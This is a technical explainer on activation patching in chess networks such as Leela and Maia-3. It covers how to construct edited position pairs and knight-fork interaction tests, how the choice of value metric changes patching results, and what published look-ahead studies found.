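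A version for studying the evaluation could keep the edits and the legality check but replace the filters. It could require a minimum change in win log odds, in either direction, and compute the Stockfish 8 terms for both positions. Pairs that differ in only one of material, threats and king safety would then be grouped by which one differs. The edits would need to include removing pieces and moving pawns. The success of this suggestion would depend on how many positions allow such isolated changes.

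### Pairs that treat two lines of play alike

Isolating a difference is harder when the experiment concerns two possible moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz asked whether Leela considers alternatives, using puzzles in which it finds two first moves likely. An edit that spoils only one of them would make Leela switch to the other, and a patch could reproduce the switch whether or not Leela had been comparing the two lines. Cruz therefore applied Jenner and colleagues' constraints to both lines, requiring both first moves to stay legal in the corrupted position but become much less likely.

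The clean positions also had to meet strict conditions:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, it gives the expected reply at least 70%, and it gives the third move at least 70% after that.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three moves long and does not end in checkmate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares, so that a patch on one square affects only one of these moves.
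- The second and third moves also land on different squares, so that the opponent's reply does not confuse the result.

The conditions left 609 of 4,062,423 puzzles, about one in 6,700. Even in this set, Leela noticeably preferred one first move in about half to two thirds of the puzzles. Cruz then grouped the puzzles by the pattern of squares involved, and the four groups in the patching results contained 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Each condition rules out an alternative explanation but leaves a smaller and less typical sample.

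Cruz excluded checkmates because Leela seemed to treat positions differently when a quick mate was likely. So sites that respond to the mate in the rook endgame above may not respond to a weakened king when no mate is available.

A replication would need the thresholds used to select the puzzles, and the two papers report them differently. Jenner and colleagues require the weak network to give the best first move a probability below 10% and the opponent's reply a probability above 50%. Cruz attributes the thresholds to Jenner and colleagues but gives them as 5% and 70%.

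### Changing two features separately

A single pair compares a position with one altered version of it. If an evaluation depends on two features together, an experimenter needs four positions, which have both features, only A, only B, or neither. For any output $f$, the interaction is

$$I = f_{AB} - f_A - f_B + f_0$$

If the effects of the two features are additive, $I$ is 0. A positive $I$ means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. $I$ depends on the scale of $f$, because effects that are additive in log odds may not be additive in probabilities.

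In the rook endgame, let A be a black king with no escape square and B an eighth rank that the black rook does not guard. The original position has both features. Putting the pawn on h6 removes A, putting the rook on a8 removes B, and making both edits removes both. Let $f$ be 1 when White is winning and 0 when the game is level. White is winning only in the original position, so $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. White's whole advantage comes from the combination, so it can't be divided between the trapped king and the unguarded rank.

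David Litman applied this design to knight forks, moves in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. For *Fork around and find out part 1* (Litman, 2026), he collected 500 positions from Lichess games in which a knight could fork the enemy king and queen without capturing anything or being open to immediate capture. He studied the smallest version of Maia-3, a chess transformer trained to imitate human players at a chosen rating. This version has 5 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7.

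Litman passed the activations at 18 depths directly to the move output and recorded the depth at which the forking move's score first exceeded 2.5, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. Maia-3 also predicts wins, draws and losses, but Litman's results are about move scores, not those predictions.

*Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (Litman, 2026) edits the boards so that the same knight move attacks only the enemy king, only the enemy queen, or neither. It deletes the queen but moves the king to another square, because chess requires a king. The new square must keep the position legal, must not let the king defend the square where the knight lands, and must not leave the king in check after the knight's move, even from another piece.

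| Target of the knight move | Edit | First exceeds 2.5 just after layer 5's attention step |
|---|---|---|
| King and queen | None | 92% |
| King only | Queen deleted | 70% |
| Queen only | King relocated | 32% |
| Neither | Both | 6% |

The check accounts for more of the pattern than the attack on the queen does. The pattern also does not seem to be just the point where Maia-3 settles on its best move. After Litman deleted the queen, the knight move remained the top choice in only 172 of the 500 positions (34%), yet about 70% of the knight moves still crossed the threshold at the same point. In the original positions, only about 18% of the second-best moves crossed it there.

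Litman also calculated the interaction from the move's scores. It stayed near 0 through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. He says this increase may or may not be significant. He concluded that Maia-3 mostly builds the fork by adding together a check and an attack on the queen.

Relocating the king is a cleaner edit than deleting the queen, because it keeps material equal, whereas deleting the queen removes nine points of the opponent's material. That imbalance may do little harm when the output is the score of one move, but it would probably overwhelm everything else when the output is the evaluation. It would then be better to move the queen to a safe square that the knight does not attack. In Litman's own example position, deleting the queen also does not make the forking move any less decisive, because the move is checkmate with or without the queen.

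To find the cause of the jump at layer 5, Litman removed the output of each attention head in that layer in turn. Without head 5, the forking move's score fell by 2.94 on average, and the move lost its top rank in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the score by at most 0.14 on average and dropped the move from the top rank in at most 11 positions, so head 5 appeared to detect forks.

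*Fork around and find out part 3* (Litman, 2026) overturned that interpretation. All the earlier positions involved knight moves, so the design could not separate forks from knight moves in general. Part 3 tested 250 positions in which a pawn forked the king and queen. Removing head 5 raised those scores by only 0.10 on average. Litman then tried knight moves that attacked a piece without seriously threatening it. Without the head, their scores rose by 0.56 when the target was a queen and by 0.13 when it was a rook, so the head had been lowering their scores.

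He also sorted knight moves by quality and by whether they created a real threat:

| Knight move | Average change in score without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Good, with a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, without a new attack | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, without a new attack | +0.78 |

Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor" that supports knight moves that make real threats and suppresses pointless ones. The results from pawn forks are good evidence that the head is not a general fork detector. The contrast between good and bad moves is less convincing, because "good" meant the model's top choice and "bad" meant a move it ranked low. A move tends to rank first partly because heads support it, so removing a head that affects knight moves would probably lower the top choices and raise the rejected ones anyway.

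Litman might have avoided the first misreading by patching. Copying head 5's output from the version in which the knight attacks neither piece would have tested only what the head does differently when there is a fork.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) later used similar board edits on a larger Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. Litman removed each head in turn and averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where removing heads changed the move's score more. As he raised the model's rating setting from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.86 layers deeper for knight forks, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. He notes that 0.86 exceeds the sum of the other two, 0.74, which would fit a fork feature that is more than a check plus an attack on the queen.

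That need not conflict with the interaction near 0 in the smaller model. The earlier result concerns the size of a move's score, and this one concerns how the average depth changes with the rating setting. Even if scores add up, there is no particular reason for average depths to do so. The comparison also leaves out $f_0$. Every type of move that Litman measured became deeper as the rating rose, so adding the two separate shifts counts this general trend twice.

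## How the choice of value metric changes the result

Each patched run of Leela outputs probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. To compare patching sites, an experimenter has to reduce these probabilities to one number. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and the choice can change which squares or attention heads look important, even if the patches are the same.

### Five measures

Let $W$, $D$ and $L$ be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and let $z_{\text{win}}$, $z_{\text{draw}}$ and $z_{\text{loss}}$ be the value head's logits (its scores before the softmax).

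- The win probability is $W$. It stays the same if probability moves between draws and losses.
- The win log odds are $\ln\frac{W}{1-W}$, which equals $z_{\text{win}} - \ln(e^{z_{\text{draw}}} + e^{z_{\text{loss}}})$. They depend only on $W$, so they also miss any exchange between draws and losses.
- The expected score is $W - L$, which runs from −1 to 1. It puts a draw halfway between a win and a loss, as tournament scoring does. A certain draw and an even gamble between winning and losing both score 0. Leela Chess Zero's search also works with this number, as Sandmann and colleagues describe.
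- The win logit minus the loss logit is $z_{\text{win}} - z_{\text{loss}} = \ln\frac{W}{L}$. The draw score cancels out, so a near-certain draw with probabilities (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and a sharp fight with (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) get the same value, 0.69.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a distance between whole distributions. With $P$ as the clean distribution and $Q$ as the patched one, it is $\sum_o P_o \ln\frac{P_o}{Q_o}$, summed over the three outcomes $o$. Any change makes it positive, but it doesn't show whether the evaluation got better or worse.

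The win score $z_{\text{win}}$ would be a poor measure on its own, because adding the same amount to all three scores changes it without changing the probabilities. To handle a similar problem in multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options, because a component can support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits.

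### Two worked examples

The probabilities in these examples are invented. Suppose that patching site A lowers the win probability from 0.95 to 0.80 in one position, and patching site B lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40 in another. Both drops are 0.15, but the reductions in log odds are very different:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.56, \qquad \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} - \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.61$$

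Sites A and B have equal effects when measured in win probability, but A's effect is about two and a half times B's in log odds. The two metrics can also rank the sites in opposite orders. If A had lowered the win probability only to 0.83, B would have the larger effect in win probability (0.15 against 0.12), but A would still have the larger effect in log odds (1.36 against 0.61).

This can only happen when the starting probabilities differ. Within one position, the log odds fall whenever $W$ falls, so both measures put all 960 combinations of square and layer in the same order. The relative sizes of the effects can still differ. From a start of 0.95, reductions of 1 and 2 in log odds lower the win probability by 0.08 and 0.23, so the larger effect is twice the smaller in log odds but about three times the smaller in win probability.

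The second example starts from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and compares four possible results of a patch:

| Patched evaluation (W, D, L) | Change in win log odds | Change in expected score | Change in win minus loss logit | KL divergence from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.81 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.81 | −0.40 | −1.50 | 0.13 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0 | −0.20 | −1.10 | 0.22 |
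| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | +0.44 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.17 |

In the first two rows, the player's chance of winning falls by the same amount, so the change in win log odds is the same. The expected score falls twice as far when that probability moves to losses as when it moves to draws. In the third row, probability moves from draws to losses, which leaves the win log odds unchanged even though this row has the largest KL divergence. In the last row, the win log odds rise, the expected score stays the same, and the difference between the win and loss logits falls. The metrics can differ in these ways within a single position.

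The trapped-rook pair that Monroe and Chalmers ran through CF-240M resembles the first row, because removing White's b2 pawn turns many of Black's wins into draws and hardly changes Black's chance of losing. The win log odds fall by 1.19, the expected score by 0.23, and the win logit minus the loss logit by 0.78. For this pair, the choice among these measures doesn't affect the direction of the change.

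### Won positions

Win probability compresses effects when the player to move is already winning. For small changes,

$$\Delta W \approx W(1-W)\,\Delta(\text{win log odds})$$

and $W(1-W)$ shrinks towards zero as $W$ approaches 1. This is called saturation. A patch that lowers the log odds by 1 takes the win probability from 50% to 27%, but only from 99% to 97%. Expected score saturates in the same way. Conversely, a change in log odds has no fixed meaning as a percentage. Jenner and colleagues illustrate a reduction of 1.88 in the log odds of a move as a fall from 50% to 13%. From 95%, the same reduction would lead to 74%.

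Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for language models because they are nearly linear in the residual stream. A component that adds to the stream therefore changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value.

The argument for log odds is weaker for Leela's evaluation. The value head has a nonlinear hidden layer of 128 numbers between the stream and the three scores, so equal additions to the stream need not produce equal changes in the scores. Log odds still avoid the compression near 100%, but the effects of separate sites may not add up in log odds.

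Log odds can also exaggerate changes that hardly matter. A fall from 99.9% to 99% reduces them by 2.31, the same as a fall from 50% to 9%, yet a chess player would call the position won both before and after the smaller change. Subtracting the loss logit from the win logit can exaggerate changes in a tiny chance of losing. In the knight endgame from the previous section, White should have almost no chance of losing while the knight is on the board. Whether Leela's estimate of that chance is 0.1% or 0.01% hardly matters in practice, but it changes this measure by 2.3.

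Very small probabilities can also cause numerical errors. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that some language models' probabilities rounded to exactly zero, which made the KL divergence infinite. An experimenter can avoid this with Leela by computing the log odds and the logarithms in the KL divergence from the three scores instead of from rounded probabilities.

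### Where the current advice comes from

Much of the advice on metrics goes back to Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They used denoising and corrupted prompts in two ways, either replacing key words with similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or adding random noise to the words' input vectors. They compared three metrics, which were the probability of the correct answer, the normalised logit difference between the correct and a wrong answer, and the KL divergence from the clean output.

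One experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last token of the subject (a token is a word or part of one) by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
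| Similar words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token dominates when patching effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit difference, the last token leads only slightly if the prompt is corrupted with similar words, and the middle tokens have the larger total effect if it is corrupted with random noise.

In another experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, including two that lower the probability of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

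When the prompts were corrupted by swapping names, logit difference, KL divergence and probability all detected the same five helpful heads. The first two also detected both harmful heads, but probability missed one. On the corrupted prompt, the model gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, short of the detection threshold of 0.027. A stronger corruption, which replaced all three names with unrelated ones, reduced the probability of the correct name to about 0.0005. Probability then detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still detected both.

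KL divergence is not a reliable substitute for logit difference here. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first part of the sentence and kept the later repetition, they found the three heads that copy the correct name using KL divergence, but missed both harmful ones. They found all five using logit difference.

The same limit applies in reverse when an experimenter uses noising on Leela in a won position. If the clean win probability is 0.97, no patch can raise it by more than 0.03. Some sites may carry evidence against the player to move, and replacing their activations would raise the evaluation. An increase from 0.97 to 0.99 is only 0.02 in probability but 1.12 in log odds, so measuring the effect in probability could make these sites look unimportant.

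The type of corruption also mattered. In the factual prompts, the peak effect in the feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with random noise than with swapping in similar words. The noise also seemed to disrupt the model in ways that real text does not. On clean sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After random noise, the weights were 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored an earlier group of heads that guides these copying heads, they recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (1.04 of the original) but only about half after noise (0.49).

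Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, and measuring logit difference rather than probability. Editing a chess position is much closer to replacing a word than to adding noise, provided the edited position still resembles ones from Leela's training. But Leela has more than one possible logit difference, because a game can be won, drawn or lost. In language models, subtracting the wrong name's logit removes the effect of any component that raises all names' logits equally. In Leela, subtracting the loss logit from the win logit removes anything that raises the chances of winning and losing in the same proportion, such as information that the position is sharp. Someone studying king safety may want to keep that information.

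### Averaging over pairs

The metric also affects how much each pair counts in an average over many pairs. Averaging changes in win probability gives more weight to balanced positions, where the same change in log odds moves the probability most. Averaging changes in log odds gives more weight to pairs with large gaps between the clean and corrupted evaluations. Dividing each pair's change by its own gap removes that weighting, but pairs with tiny gaps can then dominate the average.

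Suppose an experimenter tests two sites on two invented pairs, with gaps of 4.0 and 0.5 in win log odds:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the pair with gap 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Reduction in the pair with gap 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average reduction | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two normalised effects | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average reduction divided by average gap | 0.46 | 0.18 |

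Site A ranks first by average reduction, but site B ranks first by average normalised effect. Dividing the average reduction by the average gap puts A first again, because every site has the same divisor, which changes the scale of the raw averages but not their ranking. If some edits improve the evaluation and others worsen it, the gaps will partly cancel unless the experimenter first reverses the signs for one group.

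The choice of metric can matter a great deal in language models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a published circuit, a set of components that supposedly performs the task with John and Mary. The original researchers had replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages and found that 87% of the logit difference remained, a percentage they computed after averaging the logit differences across prompts. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, the results were substantially higher. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit did not match the full model on many prompts even when the average was near 100%.

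Wu and colleagues traced the extreme values mainly to small gaps. They searched for a separate circuit for each sentence in a grammar task and measured how far each circuit's normalised score was from a perfect 1. For one sentence, this error rose from 0.267 with 31 connections in the circuit to about 80 as they added more. Sentences with large normalised errors tended to have gaps near zero. Without normalisation, the error tended to grow with the gap, so the extreme scores came from the division rather than from especially bad circuits.

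They also found that in sentences with larger gaps, the most important connections contributed much more, while the minor ones contributed only slightly more. The minor connections therefore made up a larger share of the total when the gap was small. If Leela behaves similarly, pairs with small gaps will have more diffuse maps of patching effects even after correct normalisation, and combining them with large-gap pairs will blur the average.

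Experimenters can discard pairs with small gaps, but this changes the sample. In one task, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) kept 229 of 256 pairs after filtering this way. Which pairs are discarded also depends on the measure, because a pair can have a large gap in expected score and none in win log odds, as in the third row of the earlier table.

Normalising by something other than the gap can be just as misleading. Zhang and Nanda examined an existing measure for arithmetic prompts that divided by the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run. Replacing the numbers in the prompt usually made that probability tiny, so dividing by it greatly enlarged the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

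Raw averages are also hard to compare when the positions come from different sources. Sandmann and colleagues found somewhat smaller patching effects in puzzles that Leela fails than in puzzles it solves. They note that Leela gives the correct move a lower probability in the failed puzzles even before patching, leaving "less log-odds to lose". A smaller raw effect in those puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that the patched square matters less.

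### Later tests of the advice

The choice of measure matters more in some experiments than in others. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched for the components that determine whether a language model continues a memorised text. A search based on logit difference found a circuit of 141 connections, and a search based only on the memorised word's logit found one of 332. The smaller circuit reproduced 95% of the full model's behaviour, measured by logit difference, and the larger one reproduced 89%.

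*Weight Patching* (2026), by contrast, found nearly the same attention heads and neurons whether it used KL divergence over all possible next words or the similarity of an internal vector to a reference.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, checked their logit-difference results with a directional KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{corrupted}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

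Cheng and colleagues tested a measure that is higher when the patched output is closer to the clean one. Plain KL divergence can assign a large effect to a component even if patching it moves the output away from both the clean and corrupted runs. Cheng and colleagues found only marginal differences between their measure and logit difference, so they kept logit difference as their main metric.

The two measures could differ more in chess. Suppose the win, draw and loss probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the clean position, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the corrupted one and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) after a patch. The patch moves the win log odds all the way to their corrupted value, a normalised effect of 1. But it does so by shifting 0.2 of probability from win to loss, whereas the edit shifted it from win to draw. The patch therefore did not reproduce the edit's effect, and the directional measure reflects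 this, at 0.093 for the clean evaluation, −0.090 for the corrupted one and 0.012 for the patched one.

These studies support checking several measures, but they all concern language models. None compares measures on a win-draw-loss output, so we still don't know how often the choice of measure would change a result in Leela.

### Which measure for which question

| Question about a site | Main measure | What to check with it |
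|---|---|---|
| Does it affect the chance of winning? | Win log odds | Win probability, because large changes in log odds can be trivial in won positions |
| Does it affect the expected result? | Expected score | The draw probability, because more wins and more losses can cancel |
| Does it favour one player, leaving draws aside? | Win logit minus loss logit | Whether either probability is close to zero |
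| Does it affect the evaluation in any way? | KL divergence | The three probabilities, to find the direction |
| Does patching it reproduce the edit's effect? | Directional KL divergence | The three probabilities in all three runs |

Jenner and colleagues used the win log odds for their value results, so a new experiment that uses the same measure can be compared with theirs. The expected score is also useful because it accounts for losses. The measure should match the output under study, because one attention head in the last layer stood out in their value results but not in their results for moves.

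Reporting several measures takes almost no extra time, because running the network takes far longer than computing another number from its output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a table with one row for each patch and one column for each measure. For Leela, saving the three scores from every clean, corrupted and patched run would be enough to compute every measure later. The experimenter should still choose a main measure in advance, to avoid picking whichever gives the most striking map.

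If a site stands out on all the measures, the choice of scale is less likely to be the only reason. However, a patch that just damages the network can also move every measure in the same direction, by pushing a confident evaluation towards equal probabilities.

Disagreement between metrics can show what kind of change a patch made. Suppose a patch changes the win, draw and loss probabilities from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The expected score and the difference between the win and loss logits both stay at zero, while the win log odds rise by 0.44. The patched site may have carried information that both kings are in danger, which makes a decisive result more likely without favouring either player. An experimenter who reported only the expected score would miss this change.

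## What patching has found in Leela

Jenner and colleagues patched Leela to test for look-ahead, which they define as representing later moves and using them to choose the current one. For each of the roughly 22,500 puzzles in their dataset, they noised one square at one layer at a time and recorded how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. They then repeated the experiments, measuring win log odds instead. Later patching studies of Leela measured only effects on moves, so these repeated experiments are the main evidence about Leela's evaluation.

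### The squares that matter at each depth

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The corrupted position differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. Patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, patching h4 in a middle layer, and patching g6 in a late one.

The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. The changed square matters most in the early layers, the target square of the third move stands out in the middle layers, and the target square of the first move matters most in the final layers. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 (with a statistical error of 0.04), enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

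For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the three special ones. These maxima average 0.55 at the same layer, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. This method favors the other squares, because it picks the largest of 61 effects after measuring them, whereas the puzzle's solution fixes the third move's target square in advance.

The early and late stages follow from the architecture, but the middle one does not. If Leela's choice of the knight move did not depend on the rook's later move, there would be no obvious reason for h4 to matter more than the other squares.

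Jenner and colleagues expected the opponent's reply to matter too, but patching its squares had no comparable effect. They suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. The squares that pieces leave also matter much less than the squares where they land, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why.

The averages combine puzzles with very different effect sizes. In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked how large an effect readers should demand. Jenner answered that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. The team looked at some of those puzzles by hand and thought they could explain them, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

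### How the information moves between squares

If h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 at the end, some attention head has to move information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect on the correct move than patching any other head. They also noticed that in this head, the first move's target square often attends strongly to the third move's target square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the attention between those two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 entries.

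Jenner and colleagues tested this route by setting the single entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. They say that L12H12 moves information "backward in time" because it carries information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The timing fits the results for squares, since the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target dominates after layer 12. But in most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 is probably not the only route.

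Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, each square mostly attends to squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues looked through attention patterns and identified 78 of these piece-movement heads among the 360: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They left out pawns and kings for practical reasons, and suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads. The piece-movement heads are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

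Such heads could help Leela work out what a piece would do after its next move. Jenner and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They took the puzzles whose solution is longer than three moves, so that the third move has consequences to work out.
2. In each puzzle, they selected the heads that match the piece making the third move, such as the rook heads for a rook move.
3. In those heads, they zeroed every entry that carries information out of the third move's target square.
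4. They left one entry alone, the one to the square the piece comes from, so that Leela could still represent the move itself.

The correct move lost at least 1.5 in log odds in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same in heads for the other piece types had little effect, and so did using a random square instead of the third move's target. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, but this does not show exactly which information Leela needed. Rook heads probably also carry simpler facts, such as what a rook attacks now, and Jenner and colleagues accept that these heads have many functions unrelated to look-ahead.

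### The same experiments measured on the evaluation

Jenner and colleagues report the value results in an appendix to the NeurIPS version of their paper. Their first version covered only the policy. They expected both outputs to respond similarly, because the policy and value heads are small and most of the computation takes place in the body they share.

For squares, Jenner and colleagues plot the average reduction in win log odds at each layer, with one curve each for the changed square, the third move's target, the first move's target and the best of the other squares. They report that the overall pattern is similar to the one for moves. They give no numbers for these curves, so the evaluation has no published counterparts to the 1.88 and 0.55. The largest average effect appears to be roughly 4, but this is only an estimate from the vertical axis, whose labels run from 0 to 4. The axis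 title refers to the correct move, but the caption makes clear that the graph shows win log odds.

This similarity was not guaranteed, because the filters set no minimum for the change in win log odds. Patching the changed square at the very start of the network has a clear effect, which means that the edits also lower Leela's chances of winning on average. The pairs can therefore be used to study the evaluation, even though nobody designed them for it.

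Patching the late layers of the body would be more informative about the evaluation than about move choice, because nothing in the value head's design gives special weight to the square where the best move lands. If patching that square there still lowers the win log odds substantially, Leela has learned to store information about the likely result at that square.

The one clear difference in the attention head results is L14H3, which stood out when Jenner and colleagues patched each head's output and measured the win log odds, but not when they measured the effect on moves. Its average effect is probably about 1, estimated from the colour scale of their map, which has labels up to 1.0. An effect of that size is equivalent to a fall in win probability from 50% to 27%.

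Intervening on L12H12 reduces the win log odds by 0.49, enough to lower a win probability from 50% to 38%. Jenner and colleagues write that this happens when they "ablate" the head, but the passage discusses the patching map, so the number is most likely a patching effect. They consider L12H12 just as important for the evaluation as for moves. It looks fainter on the evaluation map only because the larger effect of L14H3 extends the colour scale, whose labels stop at 0.4 on the map for moves.

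Jenner and colleagues did not investigate what L14H3 does. One possible explanation is that it is in the last layer, where a head that writes to many squares can change most of the value head's input while hardly affecting the two squares that determine the best move's score. Lin and colleagues' whole-board features in the last layer of BT4 would fit this explanation, but they come from a different network, and nobody has linked them to a particular head in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

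Even if L14H3 spreads information over the board, it may not compute the evaluation. An earlier layer may already have computed that White is winning, with L14H3 only passing this on to the squares where the value head can use it. Noising it would have a large effect in both cases. Path patching could distinguish them by letting a change at an earlier site reach the value head only through L14H3.

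Jenner and colleagues repeated both ablations with win log odds and found that their results still held. Judging from the axis of the graph for L12H12's attention entries, the log odds fall by about 10 in the most affected puzzles, enough to turn a win probability of 99% into less than 1%. The probe for the third move uses only activations from the shared body, so it has no separate version for the evaluation. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damages Leela's play, but that other changes to them do similar damage, so the probe has not provided a specific way to intervene.

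The agreement between moves and evaluation may be due as much to the puzzles as to the shared body. Each puzzle has a single winning move, so the same tactic determines both the best move and whether the position is winning. In a quiet position with five equally good moves, a site could strongly affect the evaluation but not the choice of move, or the reverse, and puzzles can't show how often that happens.

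### The puzzles change the result

In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square. Typically the player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it, as in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the weak network finds sacrifices particularly hard, so discarding the puzzles it solves raises the proportion of sacrifices.

Patching and ablation generally had much weaker effects in the other 17% of puzzles, about 3,800, where the first two moves landed on different squares. Judging from the colour scales, patching a head's output had an average effect on the correct move of at most about 0.15 in these puzzles, compared with about 0.4 in the rest.

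For L12H12, the result reverses when the first two moves land on different squares. Zeroing the entry between the third and first moves' target squares then does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in these positions. They also checked whether the opponent's target square takes over the role of the first move's target square there, and found no meaningful sign that it does.

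A published average therefore depends on the mix of puzzles. As an invented example, suppose patching a square lowers the win log odds by 2.0 in puzzles where the first two moves share a target and by 1.0 in the others. The average is 1.83 if the first group makes up 83% of the sample and 1.47 if it makes up 47%, even though the network is the same. Jenner and colleagues did not publish this split for the win log odds, so nobody knows whether L14H3 matters equally in both groups.

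The choice of corrupted position also had a large effect. Jenner recalls in a blog post that the team first patched between unrelated puzzles from the dataset, which made many parts of Leela seem important and so didn't help to locate anything. Small edits that changed the best move for a reason that wasn't obvious were much more useful. The team also began without filtering the puzzles by difficulty, and got noisy results with often small effects. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve.

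In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz divided the puzzles more finely. His labels give each new target square the next number, so 112 means that the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. For puzzles with three-move solutions, he found:

| Label | Typical pattern | Effect of the third move's target | Heads with a strong effect |
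|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Largest | L12H12, with an average of 0.73 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that just replied | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All three moves land on the same square | Not separable from the first move's target | L11H10 and L11H13 |

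Cruz also separated puzzles that end in checkmate from the rest and found that L12H12's route from the third move's target square to the first move's target square mattered more in the checkmate puzzles. For the evaluation, this means that a site that matters across thousands of winning tactics may still have a narrower role than detecting that the player is winning.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

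Some solutions run to five or seven moves. Cruz found that patching the fifth move's target square usually had a noticeable effect on the correct first move, while patching the seventh's had a small effect. A probe for the seventh move's target square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Leela may therefore represent moves up to seven ahead, but the evidence for the seventh is weak.

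The same pattern of captures seems to matter at each stage. The target of the player's next move has the largest effect if the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last moved, and the smallest if the player is about to capture the piece that just replied. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms. In some puzzles, for instance, L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target. He derived the rule from the same data that supports it, and some groups don't fit. In one group, L12H12 carries information from the third move's target, although the rule predicts that it should mainly carry information from the fifth's.

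Another head, L12H17, has little effect in three-move puzzles but matters in longer ones, where it carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. It responds more strongly when the line does not end in mate, the opposite of L12H12. An experiment using only short mating puzzles would probably miss this head.

Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any group, even though probes could identify those squares from the activations with high accuracy. Cruz points out that Leela might still use this information indirectly, across several sites.

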